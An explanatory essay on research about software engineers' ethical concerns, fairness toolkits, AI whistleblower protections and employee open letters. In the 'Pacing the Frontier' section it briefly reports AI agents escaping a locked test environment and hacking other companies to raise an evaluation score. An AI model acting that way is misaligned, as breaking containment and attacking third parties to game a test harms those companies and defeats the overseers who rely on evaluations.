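Widder and colleagues recruited people who had concerns to talk about, so their study can't show how common these experiences are. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed a broader group of 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 123 (57 percent) said their employer's software raised at least some ethical issues. The table shows what happened to those 123 people's concerns.

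| Answer | Share of those who replied |
|---|---|
| Rarely or never told senior colleagues what they thought | 23 of 122 (19%) |
| Rarely or never able to intervene | 30 of 121 (25%) |
| Telling senior colleagues rarely or never changed the product | 31 of 116 (27%) |

So most of these practitioners had at least some influence, which is more hopeful than the interview findings. But they reported only on issues they had noticed, and someone who had once changed the wording of a consent form could truthfully say they had influence. Many people in the sample didn't work on AI, and about a third lived in Africa, partly because Olson and colleagues deliberately recruited more people from the Global South.

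Deadlines were most harmful to ethics where employers put them first. Only 22 of 180 respondents said meeting deadlines was their employer's top priority for new features, but 14 of those 22 said this priority interfered with attention to ethics. More than half of all respondents said high-quality standards came first.

Developers were less defiant when asked about a direct order. Miklian and Hoelscher (*A New Digital Divide?*, 2025) asked 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area what they would do under pressure to build something that restricted people's freedoms, such as a security feature that could help to spy on citizens. Seventy-four percent said they would still build it, and 26 percent said they would refuse or take the matter to someone more senior. The sample was not random and the question was hypothetical. Some of the 74 percent might object before complying.

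Older surveys suggest that few engineers leave over such conflicts. Bielefeldt and Canney (2016), in *Perspectives of Engineers on Ethical Dilemmas in the Workplace*, asked 504 engineers about 719 jobs. The engineers reported never facing an ethical dilemma in 31 percent of the jobs, though they may have missed some. A dilemma was the main reason for leaving in only 2 percent. Bielefeldt and Canney also cite a 1997 survey of 100 engineers in which 19 percent said an employer had tried to deter them from acting responsibly or had penalized them for it, while 34 percent said an employer had encouraged them.

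### Checklists and company training

A checklist can get a concern discussed without anyone having to be brave. If the release form requires error rates by accent, an engineer can report them without accusing her team of something. Early studies found that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists. Deng and colleagues report that by 2024, Michael Madaio and his colleagues were finding data scientists and product managers who rewrote the items to suit their own work.

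Most such tools need this rewriting because they are too general, a problem reported in more than 100 of the 161 studies. Engineers can answer a question like "Have you considered fairness?" in a second. Practitioners also told researchers that lack of time was turning their checks into box-ticking.

A tool can even make a bad system look better to people who don't understand it. In a 2023 study by Agathe Balayn and her colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then picked some to justify their model. As the loan exercise showed, common measures of fairness can conflict, so someone who chooses a measure after seeing the results can often find one the model passes. In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex. That often fails because a model can infer sex from other details, and without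 the column it's harder to check whether the model has done so.

Good training could prevent these mistakes, and companies do offer some. In Olson's survey, 45 percent of practitioners said that ethical issues were definitely part of their introduction to the job, and 14 percent said they definitely weren't. Women and Black respondents were more likely to say their introduction covered ethics, and more likely to feel that their employer valued their opinions on it. Many of these respondents lived in the Global South, so the pattern may reflect differences between countries or employers rather than training making people feel heard.

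Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, so the evidence for any particular checklist or course is mainly what practitioners say about it. They speak well of mentors and of colleagues who do similar work. They also say that regulation helps them get money and staff, because managers take legal risk seriously. China's ethics review committees could help engineers in this way, but the EU's weakened duty on AI literacy probably gives them less to cite when they ask for resources.

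Without such support, the work wears people out. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of professionals' experiences of AI bias, describes emotional and moral fatigue among those who keep raising fairness concerns in companies that prioritize speed and productivity. The engineer who quit over flood insurance told Widder and colleagues that he started later jobs trying not to get too involved, so he could leave more easily. A course might therefore work as intended when an engineer first faces an ethical problem at work, but stop having any effect after a few more.

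### Bad teaching or too little power

There are two main explanations for why so little of what engineers learn seems to affect the products they build. One is that universities taught them badly, so they don't see ethical problems or don't know what to do about them. The other is that they see the problems and know what to do, but can't make their employers act.

The flood insurance case supports the second, since the man had the same conscience and much the same skills when the client dismissed him as when he got a crane bug fixed. Professional codes give engineers little leverage in such cases. Rottmann (2025), in *Science, Business, and Public good*, notes that their clauses about putting the public first are vague and largely unenforceable. She also cites research on American mining engineers who tried to act responsibly but lacked the authority.

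The misused toolkits support the first explanation, since more authority would only have made those practitioners more confident about releasing unfair models. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, more than 120 report that practitioners lack expertise or training, and more than 120 report that companies give responsible AI low priority, so at least 81 report both. These counts don't show which problem is bigger. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and people may find it easier to blame an employer than to describe their own mistakes.

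Records showing at what stage engineers' concerns are dropped would be better evidence. Suppose two companies each have 100 models that fail one group of users. At company A, engineers find few of the faults, but the company fixes most of those they find. At company B, engineers find many, but the company ignores most of them.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults engineers find | 20 | 70 |
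| Faults the company fixes | 16 | 14 |
| Fixed if training helps engineers find 20 more | 32 | 18 |
| Fixed if the company fixes 80% of what they find | 16 | 56 |

Training would double repairs at A but add only four at B, where engineers need authority. An outsider might miss this difference because the companies fix almost the same number of faults.

Real records would be harder to interpret, because engineers who expect to be refused may stop looking for faults. A low count could then reflect powerlessness rather than ignorance. A large company could separate these explanations by randomly giving teams training, the right to delay a release for two weeks without a manager's approval, both, or neither. If training alone led to more repairs, poor teaching was a large part of the problem. If training helped only the teams that could delay a release, engineers had needed both.

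The explanations also overlap, because a course can teach people how to gain influence. Widder and colleagues want ethics training to help engineers spot problems and also build the power, including collective power, to resolve them. The Virginia students who rehearsed difficult conversations got some of this training, but a course can't give engineers savings or a secure visa.

### Legal protection for people who speak up

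An engineer who can't get a concern addressed inside the company can consider reporting it outside. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report breaches of the law. Some states go further. New York, for example, also protects people who report serious and specific risks to public health or safety, according to the guide *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. To be protected from retaliation, an employee typically needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports.

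Whistleblower protections leave a gap for AI because a dangerous system may be legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," and also objected to broad confidentiality agreements. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

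By late 2026 the law had closed only part of this gap:

- **California:** The state's 2025 AI safety law includes whistleblower protections. Late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, so an engineer should check whether she is covered before she relies on it.
- **United States:** Senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but federal protection was still a proposal in August 2026. In September, senators were negotiating a broader AI safety bill, according to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.
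- **European Union:** Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* gives August 2026 as the start of protection under Article 87 of the AI Act, which concerns people who report breaches of the Act. Harms that the Act doesn't prohibit may still fall outside it.

The delay in Washington is a little surprising, because whistleblower protection is among the less controversial ideas in AI policy. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, even industry figures who usually oppose regulation have objected to it less than one might expect.

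Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees considering speaking up may still conclude that it is risky.

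Companies' internal channels could spare employees that risk if employees trusted them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that Koch founded, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only frontier AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that reports under that policy go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company. One AI company employee told the initiative that they expected subtle consequences for using official channels, rather than dismissal. A law against firing whistleblowers does little to prevent subtler retaliation, such as leaving them out of interesting projects.

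### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees can lower the risk by acting together. On 28 July 2026, AI company staff published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. All 1,134 first-day signatories worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by early August.

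A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident rattled OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said it had forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter is a weak test of whether employees will defy their employers, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and OpenAI publicly supported its aims in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing it was therefore much safer than telling a manager that a release has to wait. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees took a bigger risk when they urged their companies, in another letter, to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the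 use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time.

Both letters show that AI workers can organize quickly, but only one of Widder's 21 interviewees brought up collective action, and he had tried to organize a union alone.

No published evidence links signing the letter "Pacing the Frontier" to ethics training. An alarming incident and the approval of senior people are enough to explain why so many signed. A researcher could ask signatories and colleagues in similar jobs whether their degrees had included a compulsory ethics course. Even a clear difference would only show that trained people are more willing to sign a letter, which they can do without ever testing how their own systems perform for different groups of people.

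### When AI writes the code

AI now writes much of the code at leading AI companies, but the share it writes is weak evidence of who makes the design decisions. The appointment line's 8 percent limit may be a single line of code in a very long program, yet choosing that number did more to determine how the system treats patients than writing the code around it.

Drawing on a large international survey of developers, Krzywdzinski (2026) reports in *What do software developers think about the automation of their work* that as automation increases, the tasks left to people become less standardized and still require solving problems and working with others. For an engineer, these tasks probably include deciding what a system is for, which errors matter most, what to test and whether the results justify a release. She can unintentionally leave these decisions to a coding agent, because it will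 often fill in whatever she doesn't specify.

Suppose she asks an agent to test the appointment line against the 8 percent limit. It writes a correct test and reports 6.5 percent, which passes. If she had asked it to apply the limit to each accent group separately, the line would have failed. A good agent might suggest the split unprompted, but she would still have to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

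Courses could prepare students for this by teaching them to write ethical demands as requirements that someone can test. Deng and colleagues report that some software engineering researchers have proposed adding fairness and transparency to requirements classes, where students learn to specify what a system must do. Most of the ethics courses described earlier have students analyze a case or argue a position. Stoyanovich's course, in which students audit an automated system, comes closer to teaching this skill. A teacher could also give students an agent's code with a passing test report and ask what the tests left out.

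Some of these decisions are getting harder. Practitioners told researchers that they struggle to define a "fair" output for generative AI, which can produce almost anything. An engineer who builds on another company's model also can't choose its training data and may know little about it, so she has to decide whether to trust the supplier and how to check. A course that treats bias only as a problem of collecting better data won't help her much with that.

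Automation could also change how much power engineers have. Krzywdzinski found that developers in highly automated workplaces worry more about their future job security, and people who fear for their jobs have more reason to keep quiet. But automation also makes code faster to write, which weakens the common excuse that a fix would take too much work. The manager who thought that about switching off location tracking would find it harder to argue if an agent could write the change in an afternoon. Faster coding would presumably make no difference to the insurance client who didn't care. If lack of time was the main obstacle, companies should now be fixing a larger share of the faults their engineers report, and a company with good records could already check whether it is.
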